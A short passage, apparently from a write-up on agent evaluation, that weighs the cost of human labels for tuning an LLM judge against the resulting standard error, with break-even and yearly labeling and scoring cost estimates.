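Thirty of the separate tuning labels that Arawjo recommends would cost $1,500, leaving $3,500 for the evaluation. The weak judge's standard error would rise from 4.6 to 5.4 points if tuning changes nothing, but fall to 2.9 if tuning raises specificity from 60% to 95%. The team breaks even if specificity reaches about 77%, and it gains more if it can reuse the improved judge.

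Rescoring the 97 labeled runs after a change to the judge costs about $5. A change to the agent costs far more because it requires new labels. If the team updates its agent every month and collects only 30 labels each time, it will spend $18,000 a year on labels. Having the judge score 3,000 runs a month would cost $1,800 a year.
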